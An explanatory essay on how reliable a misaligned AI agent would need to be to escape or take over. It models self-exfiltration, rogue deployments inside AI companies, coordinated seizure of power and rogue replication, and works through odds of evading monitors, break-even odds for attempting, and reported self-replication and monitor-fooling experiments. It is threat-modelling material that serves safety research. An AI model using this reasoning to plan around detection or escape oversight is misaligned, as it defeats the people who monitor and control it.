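# How reliable a misaligned AI agent would have to be to cause a catastrophe

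## What a misaligned agent's attempt is and how it can fail

A misaligned agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards an end its developers and users did not intend. In many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, such an agent completes a long chain of actions that people would stop if they noticed it. Researchers often judge how near that danger is by looking at the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Length alone is not enough, because an agent that finishes a long task half the time may still be very unlikely to finish one without making a mistake that exposes it.

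In an invented example, an AI agent that looks after a software company's servers sets out to copy itself to machines the company does not control. It has to find a password, open an account with a cloud provider, pay for the account, move a very large file out in pieces, start the copy, and hide all of this from the people who read the security logs. This might take about a hundred actions. A mistyped command probably would not stop the agent, since it can read the error message and try again. An engineer who wonders why so much data is leaving the network might stop it, and so might an expired password, even if nobody suspects anything.

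An attempt is the whole chain of actions by which an agent tries to reach a harmful end. Retyping a command is part of the same attempt, but going back to the beginning after a collapse starts a new one. If the copy in the example runs, the result is a rogue deployment, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the report. It judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In a passage that Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes, METR added that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale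 from an active investigation by the company.

An agent can make an attempt without a rogue deployment. For example, an agent that plants a flaw in code its users asked it to write has permission to run the whole time.

### Kinds of failure

The two most important facts about a failure here are whether anyone recognises it and whether the agent can try again. A visible failure is an error that people or monitoring systems notice and recognise as a sign of harmful intent or loss of control. A quiet failure sets the agent back but reveals neither, so the agent can try again. A terminal failure prevents any further attempt. A failure can be visible without being terminal, and the reverse is also possible. Here are the four combinations for the agent trying to copy itself.

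| | The agent can try again | The agent cannot try again |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody recognises the failure** | A cloud provider rejects the payment, and the agent goes to another provider. It loses some time. | The company replaces the model on its ordinary schedule before the file transfer finishes. The danger passes, and nobody learns that it existed. |
| **People recognise the failure** | An engineer spots the transfer and blocks it, but other copies of the model with the same aim keep working elsewhere in the company. The next attempt meets people who are on their guard. | An engineer spots the transfer, and the company shuts down every copy of the model. The attempt is over, and people have evidence of what the model tried to do. |

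How reliable the agent must be depends on which of these outcomes its failures lead to. If all its failures are quiet, even a fairly unreliable agent may eventually succeed, because its errors only use up time and computing power. If one visible failure would end the attempt, for example by alerting the security team, the agent has to get through every action without one. If the agent can try again after a visible failure, the reliability it needs is harder to estimate, because much depends on how people respond. They may read the logs more closely, take away permissions or retrain the model, or they may do very little.

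A failure that nobody notices can end an attempt as surely as a shutdown does, but it leaves no incident to report. A short list of known attempts is therefore weak evidence that few took place.

Someone can see a failure without recognizing it as part of an attempt. An engineer may see a failed login and attribute it to a software fault. But logs persist, and someone may go through them a week later and recognize the failure. Error recovery means noticing a mistake and undoing or working around it before someone recognizes it or it ends the attempt. The agent therefore has a deadline for error recovery, and may not know when it is.

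### How METR measures a time horizon

Whether any existing model could complete such a chain is partly an empirical question, and the most common measure used to address it is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50 or 80 percent.

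The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours.

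People made over 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and for many of these tasks it paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating the others' times. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (multiply the n times together and take the nth root). METR chose this because some people take far longer than others and it did not want them to dominate the figure, METR researcher David Rein said in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Where METR had no usable human time, it used an estimate. It did this for 21 tasks in the original set, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that it did so for 29 percent of the larger set of 228 tasks it now uses.

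AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a model with software that lets it run commands and read the results. A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. If a task's score is a matter of degree, METR bases the passing threshold on human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's results:

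p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that best match the agent's passes and fails. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate. METR (2026) writes this as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) in a March note on its modelling assumptions. For 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is one quarter.

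For example, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, cites METR's time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, as about 55 minutes at 50 percent success and about 20 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio between the two, a little under three, is the model's reliability gap at 80 percent. Together, the two horizons give a β of roughly 1.37, which determines the rest of the curve. The predicted chance of success is about 96 percent on a five-minute task, 26 percent on a two-hour task and 5 percent on an eight-hour task.

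### What the number means

A model that succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks at its horizon may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can also complete tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes and still finished several tasks of more than four hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore uses the term loosely when it refers to the longest task a model can complete.

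If a misaligned agent fails at a step without being noticed, it can try again, but retrying only helps if the agent sometimes succeeds at that step. If it always fails, it has to find another route.

Similarly, within a single run, METR marks the result, so an agent that makes a mistake and repairs the damage before submitting still passes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that the horizon therefore counts the agent's own recovery during a run. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that very few of their tasks punish single mistakes, the main exception being an answer submitted too early. Nearly every error in these tests is therefore quiet, in the sense used above. The agent in the invented case can't assume that errors in its hundred actions would be quiet too.

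A time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes people. It is often mistaken for the length of time that an agent can work on its own. In a January note on misreadings of the metric, METR (2026) described it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate. The calculation does not include the time the agent itself takes, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the people they had timed, they got a horizon of around an hour and a half, although the pay covered up to eight hours of work on a task. They thought this was artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early.

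A hundred actions also do not convert to a fixed number of hours. Rein told AXRP that the number of actions a task requires is one intuition for what the metric is meant to capture, but that it is hard to pin down. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Our agent's attempt does not fit this rule neatly, because many of its actions would be trivial alone. They form a single task mainly because later actions depend on earlier ones and one exposure can undo them all.

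The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

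People use horizons mostly for forecasting, through the doubling time, which is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50 percent horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes a little under six years. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with its larger set of tasks, keeping the old estimates for the earliest models, and got a doubling time of 196 days.

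The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual models' horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person's time and another's would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the trend's slope, but it matters a great deal for judging whether a particular model can complete a particular task.

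The remaining questions are how reliable an agent must be to complete an attempt, given the mix of quiet, visible and terminal failures it faces, and whether published time horizons can show if a model is that reliable. METR reports these horizons at success rates of 50 and 80 percent.

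## The arithmetic of finishing an attempt before a visible failure

The simplest attempt to analyse is one in which every step must succeed and any error ends it. Suppose that each of the hundred actions in the invented example has a 99 percent chance of going right. The chance that the first two both go right is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. Every further action multiplies the result by 0.99 again, and after a hundred of them it has fallen to 37 percent. If p is the chance of success at each step and n is the number of steps, the chance of finishing is

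P = p^n

An agent that gets 99 actions in 100 right would therefore fail in nearly two out of three attempts to copy itself. Solving for p gives the required success rate per step, p = P^(1/n). A 90 percent chance of finishing a hundred steps requires a success rate of 99.9 percent per step, or about one error in a thousand actions. The table gives the highest tolerable error rate per step.

| Number of steps | For a 50% chance of finishing | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
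|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.69% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 0.011% | 0.0010% |

An agent needs an error rate about ten times lower to have the same chance of finishing an attempt ten times as long before a visible failure. Raising that chance from 50 to 99 percent for an attempt of the same length takes an error rate about 70 times lower.

Ord (2025) uses this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* to ask why agents do worse on longer tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. This arithmetic assumes only a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, is the same at step 90 as at step 2. Checking whether real agents follow this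 pattern means fitting curves to test results.

Ord also notes that this model gives the same result however finely one divides the task. If each of the hundred actions consists of ten smaller ones, a 99 percent success rate per action is equivalent to about 99.9 percent per smaller action. A figure for reliability per step therefore means little without a definition of a step.

Real steps are not equally hard. The chance of finishing is still the product of the separate chances, but one hard step can lower it more than many easy ones combined. If 99 of the actions each succeed 99.9 percent of the time and the last, say getting past a cloud provider's identity check, succeeds half the time, the agent finishes about 45 percent of the time. That single check lowers the chance of finishing as much as 69 steps at 99 percent would.

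### When only some errors are fatal

A mistyped command would not stop the agent in the example, so the calculation above is too harsh on it. Let e be the error rate per step and f the share of errors that are both visible and terminal. Suppose the remaining errors are quiet and the agent can simply repeat the step. The chance of finishing is then roughly

P = (1 − ef)^n

If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps and one error in ten is fatal, the chance of a fatal error at each step is 0.1 percent, and the agent completes a hundred steps about 90 percent of the time. The agent that finished 37 percent of the time had the same error rate, but every error was fatal.

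The result of this formula depends only on the product of e and f. An agent that errs on 10 percent of its actions, with one error in a hundred fatal, also finishes about 90 percent of the time. The people monitoring an agent may be able to raise f even if they cannot change e. If better monitoring raised the fatal share from a tenth to a half, the agent with the 1 percent error rate would finish about 60 percent of the time instead of 90.

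The rest of this arithmetic assumes that a visible failure always ends the attempt.

### Trying again

The agent may have to repeat a step many times, and each repetition is another chance for someone to notice. Suppose each try ends in success with probability s, in visible failure with probability v, or in quiet failure with the remaining probability q = 1 − s − v. After a quiet failure the agent is back where it was and tries again. Call its chance of eventual success x. It either succeeds now, or fails quietly and faces the same chance x once more:

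x = s + qx

Rearranging gives x = s/(1 − q), and since 1 − q is the same as s + v,

x = s/(s + v)

An agent that succeeds on half its tries and exposes itself on the other half (s = 0.5, v = 0.5) has a 50 percent chance of eventual success, because it never gets a second try. A much weaker agent that succeeds on only 5 percent of its tries but exposes itself on only 0.5 percent has a 91 percent chance (0.05/0.055).

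The weaker agent does better because most of its failures go unnoticed, so it can try again. In a thousand attempts it would average 50 successes, 5 exposures and 945 unnoticed failures. The outcome depends on whether a success or an exposure comes first, and successes are ten times as common. Halving both s and v would keep those odds at ten to one but double the average time the agent takes. To have a 90 percent chance of eventually succeeding, an agent must be nine times as likely to succeed as to be exposed on each attempt, and for a 99 percent chance it must be 99 times as likely.

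These odds apply to getting past one obstacle. If the attempt has a hundred such obstacles in a row, the agent's chance of getting past all of them is 0.91^100, which is less than one in ten thousand. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need about 950 successes per exposure at each obstacle. So an agent can be fairly unreliable if it faces one difficult barrier that it can test quietly, but it must be nearly perfect at each step of a long chain that is being watched.

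Patience also has a price. The weaker agent needs about 18 tries on average before the matter is settled either way. If it has time for only k tries, its chance of success falls to

(1 − q^k) × s/(s + v)

The agent's chance of success is 39 percent with ten tries and 86 percent with fifty. An ordinary event, such as the company replacing the model on schedule, can also lower this chance by ending the attempt without anyone recognising it. If each try has a 2 percent chance of ending this way, that 2 percent is added to v in the denominator, and the agent's chance of eventual success drops from 91 to 67 percent.

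The derivation also assumes that the chances of success and of visible failure are the same on every try, which is doubtful. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of a given length and always failed on others. Suppose the weaker agent's 5 percent is similarly an average of a 10 percent success rate per try on half of the obstacles it might meet and zero on the other half. Its chance of eventual success is then about 48 percent instead of 91, because it keeps trying the impossible obstacles until someone notices. An agent that learned from its quiet failures could do better than the formula predicts. But repeated failures can also make detection more likely, since an engineer who ignores one failed login may look into the thirtieth.

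METR's time horizon helps estimate s but hardly helps estimate v, because nearly every error in its tests is quiet. Of two agents with the same horizon, one could expose itself ten times as often as the other. Suppose both succeed on 5 percent of tries, but the first exposes itself on 0.5 percent and the second on 5 percent. If they keep trying, the first has a 91 percent chance of succeeding before it is exposed, and the second has a 50 percent chance.

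### Many copies at once

A misaligned model might coordinate many copies of itself run by the same company. Suppose that 100 copies each carry out part of an attempt, that each has a 1 percent chance of being exposed, and that exposing one exposes them all. The chance that none is exposed is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, the same as for 100 steps that each carry a 1 percent risk. To raise that chance to 90 percent, each copy's risk would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

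The result is different if the copies work on the same obstacle separately and one success is enough. A hundred copies reach both their first success and their first exposure about a hundred times sooner than one copy would. The ratio of s to v stays the same, so the chance that success comes first barely changes. But the copies can make more tries in a limited time. The weaker agent above had a 39 percent chance if it could fit in only ten tries. Ten copies could make a hundred tries in the same period, which would bring the chance close to the full 91 percent.

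This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently, like separate rolls of a die. But copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they probably share many blind spots. If none of them knows that the company flags every transfer above a certain size, they will all set off the same alarm, an example of a common-cause failure. In an essay on the conditions under which AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that copies are also highly correlated in whether they are misaligned, and that some correlation probably persists across successive generations of models and across companies that train in similar ways.

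If the copies' risks of exposure are correlated, it is less likely that any copy is exposed, but more copies tend to be exposed when it does happen. If every exposure came from a cause that all 100 copies share, there would be a 99 percent chance that none was exposed and a 1 percent chance that all were. If shared causes accounted for half of each copy's risk, the chance that none was exposed would be about 60 percent, compared with 37 percent if the risks were independent. The average number of exposed copies is one in all three cases, so the average alone is not enough to work out the chance that every copy goes undetected.

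Correlation between copies makes it less likely that at least one succeeds. If 100 copies each try once with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent when their results are independent. When they all succeed or fail for the same reason, it is 5 percent, the same as for a single copy. Copies prone to the same mistakes are also poor at checking each other's work.

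The steps of a single attempt can also share a cause of failure. If nine companies in ten have weak monitoring, an agent might get through each step 99.9 percent of the time at those companies and 91 percent of the time at the tenth, which has strong monitoring. Its average success rate per step across all the companies is then 99 percent. If the rate were 99 percent at every company, the agent would complete a hundred steps about 37 percent of the time. In this example it completes them about 81 percent of the time, because the company with strong monitoring accounts for most of the average error rate but only a tenth of the attempts. Ord describes the same effect in groups of people with different abilities and in sets of tasks with different difficulties, in which success falls more slowly with length than a single constant hazard rate would predict. Raising an average success rate to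 the power n can therefore make a long attempt look much less likely to succeed than it is.

### When an attempt is worth making

How likely an attempt is to succeed and whether the agent would make it are separate questions. An agent might go ahead at very poor odds if it had little to lose, or hold back at good ones if it were content as things stood. Let S be the value the agent places on success, F the value it places on failure, and W the value of waiting, which covers whatever it would do otherwise, including trying later. If P is its chance of success, the expected value of trying is P × S + (1 − P) × F. Setting this equal to W and solving for P gives the break-even odds:

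p* = (W − F)/(S − F)

An agent that maximises expected value makes the attempt if its chance of success is above p*, and otherwise waits. This threshold applies to the attempt as a whole, not to a single step.

Suppose the agent that wants to copy itself values success at 100 and failure at 0. If it expects the company to replace it next week whatever it does, so that waiting is worth only 5, it breaks even at a 5 percent chance of success. If it expects to keep running for years and to get most of what it wants from its ordinary work, so that waiting is worth 80, it breaks even at 80 percent. Over a hundred steps in which any error ends the attempt, the agent facing replacement would go ahead with a success rate of 97.0 percent per step, while the agent that expects to keep running would wait until it reached 99.8 percent. The first would accept an error rate about 13 times as high as the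 second for the same task.

The break-even odds also depend on how bad failure would be for the agent. If the company would retrain a captured agent to work against its old aims, the agent might value failure at −100. The break-even odds would then rise from 5 to about 53 percent for the agent facing replacement, and from 80 to 90 percent for the contented one.

Break-even odds also affect how much warning people get. If agents try as soon as their odds of success reach 5 percent, 19 out of 20 early attempts fail, and some of those failures will be visible. If they wait until their odds reach 80 percent, most of the first attempts succeed.

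In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether an AI would behave well during training in order to gain power later. He gives an extreme example of gambling at poor odds, in which a model wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally. If it makes paperclips during training, it will produce perhaps a dozen before its developers catch and modify it. If it plays along and later takes part in a successful takeover, it can make 10^70. If a failed takeover yields no paperclips, playing along breaks even when the chance of success is 12 divided by 10^70, so almost any chance of takeover is worth pursuing. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism.

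Carlsmith does not think most goals work this way. If the model only wants at least one paperclip to exist, the dozen it can make now give it nearly everything it wants. Taking over the world would still help a little, since it could build spares and recheck its count, but W is almost as large as S, so the break-even odds are close to 100 percent. A modest goal doesn't guarantee caution, though. If the same model cannot make even one paperclip in training, it has, in Carlsmith's words, "nothing else going on", so W falls to the level of F and any chance of success is enough.

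Several of Carlsmith's other points concern the size of S. A model that cares only about the next six months gains nothing from an escape that becomes possible in a year. A model from a second-tier laboratory might expect many AI systems with different goals to compete for power after a takeover, and might get little or none of it. Carlsmith also draws a comparison with human ambition. Most people would benefit from a billion dollars and would cross the street to collect it, but few try to found a billion-dollar company, because the attempt takes a lot of effort and usually fails.

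The value of waiting depends heavily on whether a later model would share the current model's goals. In another of Carlsmith's examples, one model cannot escape but its successor two generations later can. If the successor will have the same goals, the earlier model loses little by waiting, so its break-even odds are high. Waiting is worth much less if training will give the successor different goals, and an attempt now may be the earlier model's only chance.

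In the later essay on power-seeking, Carlsmith describes the agent's choice in terms close to S, F and W, and adds the agent's dislike of what it would have to do along the way. His example is an employee who has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company and would have to live on the run if she succeeded. With invented numbers, she might value her job at 50, life on the run with the money at 80, and getting caught at −100. She would break her own moral rules whether or not she got away with it, and if that lowers both S and F by 10, she needs an 89 percent chance of success to break even. With only an even chance, she stays in her job.

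### How much an AI would have to lose

Much of the disagreement about whether AI systems would gamble is about W, the value an AI expects if it does nothing. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law keeps W low. AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and a company has strong reason to switch off or reprogram a system that pursues its own goals. A misaligned AI therefore expects to lose everything if it does nothing. Threatening to punish a failed attempt would not deter it, because it cannot end up worse off than it already expects to be. W is then about equal to F, so the break-even odds are near zero.

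Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. If humans attack, an AI gets 0 for ignoring them and 1,000 for attacking back. If humans ignore it, it gets 3,000 for ignoring them and 5,000 for attacking. Attacking gives the AI a higher payoff whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans because the payoffs are symmetric. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

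Salib and Goldstein argue that the choice to fight depends on whether fighting is worth more than cooperating, not only on the odds of winning. In their example, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left, so fighting is worth 40 percent of the total to each. In the terms used here, S is 80 and F is 0. An AI that expected half of all resources under peace would prefer war only if its odds of winning were above 62.5 percent. Salib and Goldstein propose raising W by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that each side gains more from years of trade than from a fight. They doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough on its own, partly because AI systems would have little reason to trust humans to keep honouring it. They also accept that these measures would not restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI, since it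 could win while losing very little and would have little to gain from trade.

Readers of Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argued about the same quantity in the comments. One thought the value such AIs would place on peaceful alternatives was very close to zero, because their values would overlap with ours almost nowhere and humans could not credibly promise them a share of the future. Another, Matthew Barnett, replied to the essay that even an easy takeover may not be worth it if an AI could get very rich through trade and compromise. Responding to criticism of his earlier work, Carlsmith wrote that he knew of no very clean argument for expecting AIs to attempt a takeover if they could not succeed easily. He saw a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. That is consistent with the formula, because when success is nearly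 certain, F hardly matters and the agent only has to prefer S to W. At middling odds, whether an attempt is worthwhile depends on all three values, and nobody has measured them for a real misaligned system.

These values may also differ between a single copy of an AI and all its copies together. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player, arguing that identical copies with identical goals would act as one if they could coordinate. Carlsmith points out that copies might instead be selfish, each wanting power for itself. A selfish copy that expects to be shut down has a low W even if the model as a whole has good prospects, and it might make a reckless attempt that exposes the other copies.

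### Attitudes to risk

The same resources can give very different break-even odds, depending on how much an agent values having more of them. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, consider an AI that values resources in direct proportion to their quantity and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from trying, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. They propose training AI systems to be risk-averse instead, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. In their main example, the value of having w dollars is

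u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

W never rises above 1, so the AI values even the whole universe barely more than a few hundred dollars. If the AI were certain of receiving $100, W would be 0.63, and it would need a 63 percent chance of success before it rebelled. If it were certain of receiving $394, it would need a 98 percent chance. Thornley and MacAskill assume that the AI sees only a 51 percent chance that humans will pay, so the offer of $394 is just enough to outweigh a 50 percent chance of taking over.

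The scheme fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to get paid, because no payment can make up the difference. Too much risk aversion causes another problem, because an extremely cautious AI would avoid large attempts but prefer small, safe thefts to cooperating. It would rather take a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

Recent models seem to be moving towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens in a game and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. A risk-neutral player would be indifferent when the guaranteed amount was 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Many of the newest models applied the same expected-value calculation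 to very different situations. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all, so greater capability does not automatically make models more risk-neutral.

This gives some support to describing models' choices with expected value, at least when someone tells them the odds. But all the main gambles had even odds, and the cases that matter most here involve a small chance of a very large gain. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. An agent deciding whether to copy itself would have to estimate its own chance of success, and might get it badly wrong.

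Developers may be able to change these attitudes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character, including the value curve above, and trained four open-weight models to act like it. The models became substantially more risk-averse, and the effect partly carried over to choices about computing time and to decisions made through a software tool. Gemma models took on the character much more readily than Qwen models, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble close to the intended break-even point. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This kind of training can raise break-even odds, but it cannot yet set them very precisely.

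## Which catastrophe scenarios tolerate errors

An agent that makes an error on one step in a hundred may be far too unreliable to cause one kind of catastrophe but reliable enough to cause another. The reliability it needs depends on how many steps must go right, whether its errors look different from ordinary software faults, whether being discovered once ends the attempt, and whether other copies of the agent can continue after a discovery. The scenarios that researchers worry about most differ widely on all these points.

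### A single coordinated seizure of power

In the most dramatic scenario, AI systems overpower the world's governments in one concerted move. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR wrote that a number of researchers had predicted something like this, but that there was widespread disagreement about how likely it was. METR thought the necessary abilities were far off and looked instead at two precursors: a more than tenfold speed-up of AI research, and the ability of AI systems to spread and survive on their own.

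To seize power, AI systems would need to prepare in secret for a long time and then succeed at many things within a short period. Suppose they try to disable 20 centres of resistance and have a 90 percent chance with each. If the failures are independent, their chance of success is 12 percent when they must disable all 20 and 99 percent when 15 are enough. The total number of steps therefore matters less than how many of them have no substitute. A group of AI systems that is barely strong enough needs almost everything to go right, while a much stronger one can fail at a quarter of what it tries and still succeed.

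Preparing for extra targets helps the plan tolerate failures once it is under way, but it also makes the plan slightly more likely to be discovered beforehand. If preparing for each target carries a 1 percent risk of exposure, the AI systems' preparations would go unnoticed 86 percent of the time with 15 targets and 82 percent with 20.

The agents also could not rehearse the whole plan. METR observed in the same evaluation that earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. Agents have improved since then, but with a plan that nobody has ever carried out, they would have few chances to fail unnoticed and learn from their mistakes. People might mistake an odd login during the preparation for a technical fault, but they would recognize an open attack on a government, and if it failed,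 they would be looking for any copies that survived.

### A rogue deployment inside an AI company

A rogue deployment inside an AI company is a smaller undertaking, but it runs on machines that the company owns, logs and can switch off. It also has to stay hidden for as long as it runs, so its risk of failure grows with time as well as with the number of steps. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent a day, the deployment has about a 40 percent chance of lasting 90 days. To raise that to 90 percent, it would have to cut the daily risk to about 0.12 percent.

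How long a rogue deployment has to last depends on its purpose. If the agents only need two days to copy the model's weights to outside machines, a 1 percent daily risk of discovery gives them a 98 percent chance of staying hidden long enough. A deployment that serves as a lasting base for other work can tolerate much less daily risk. METR judged that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust, which fits this difference. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

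An agent that makes no mistakes can still expose itself through its written planning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the company had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do much of their planning in written reasoning, so METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for them. A more reliable agent would still face this risk unless it could also plan without writing anything revealing.

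The actions themselves are harder to tell from normal work. Agents at AI companies start computing jobs, move files and change settings all day, and many of those jobs fail. An investigator with a reason to look can compare the jobs with what people asked for, so surviving an investigation is much harder than avoiding an alarm. Other copies of the model may have the same aim, but the company can withdraw them all at once if it realises they share the problem.

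### Rogue replication

If copies of the agent get out of the company and keep spreading, being discovered once no longer ends the attempt. METR set out this threat model, rogue replication, in November 2024. METR's 2025 evaluation describes rogue replication as AI systems getting and keeping the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and evading attempts to shut those resources down. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists three main ingredients of METR's earlier work on the subject and of similar threat models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind: acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement.

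An agent obtains money or computing power, copies the model onto new machines, starts the copy, and keeps it running while security teams try to remove it. The new copy then repeats these steps. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, point out that people can contain such an agent only by disabling every copy.

A simple model shows how far a population can absorb losses. Suppose each copy makes new copies at an average rate of b per day and people shut copies down at a rate of d per day. Let z be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually die out. Either people shut the copy down first, or it makes a second copy first and both lines then have to die out:

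z = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × z²

The chance that the population dies out is the smaller of the two solutions, z = 1 and z = d/b. The ratio R = b/d is the average number of copies that each copy makes before people shut it down. The population is certain to die out if R is 1 or less, and otherwise its chance of dying out is 1/R.

If each copy takes four days to make another and lasts ten days on average, it makes an average of 2.5 copies, so R is 2.5. A single copy and its descendants then die out 40 percent of the time. If five copies start separately, all five lines die out only 1 percent of the time, so the attempt can survive even if people shut down many copies.

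Self-replication tolerates errors well only when R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is shut down, is well above 1. Errors that halve the copying rate also halve R. If R falls from 10 to 5, the chance that a lone copy's lineage dies out rises only from 10 to 20 percent. If R falls from 1.5 to 0.75, the lineage is certain to die out. Defenders can also halve R by halving the time that copies survive.

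The formula also assumes that copies fail independently. A software update that closes the one security hole they all use would be a common-cause failure, and might remove most of the population in a week. Copies that can find new ways in would be less vulnerable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, adds that replication creates evolutionary pressure, because copies that are better at avoiding detection or making money will outnumber the rest. The population could then become more reliable even if no individual copy learned anything.

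#### What researchers have tested since 2024

Air and colleagues asked agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's best model succeeded in about one run in sixteen in its May 2025 version and about four in five in its February 2026 version. After a single instruction, one model whose weights anyone can download copied itself from machine to machine across three continents until the researchers stopped it.

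Even the weaker results would be enough for rapid growth if suitable machines were plentiful. A copy that tried once an hour and succeeded one time in sixteen would make about 1.5 copies a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would make R about 15. But the test servers had no defences, and the agents knew where to find them. The researchers think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding servers that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable. They did not test how often the agents would set off an alarm, so their success rates are little help in estimating d.

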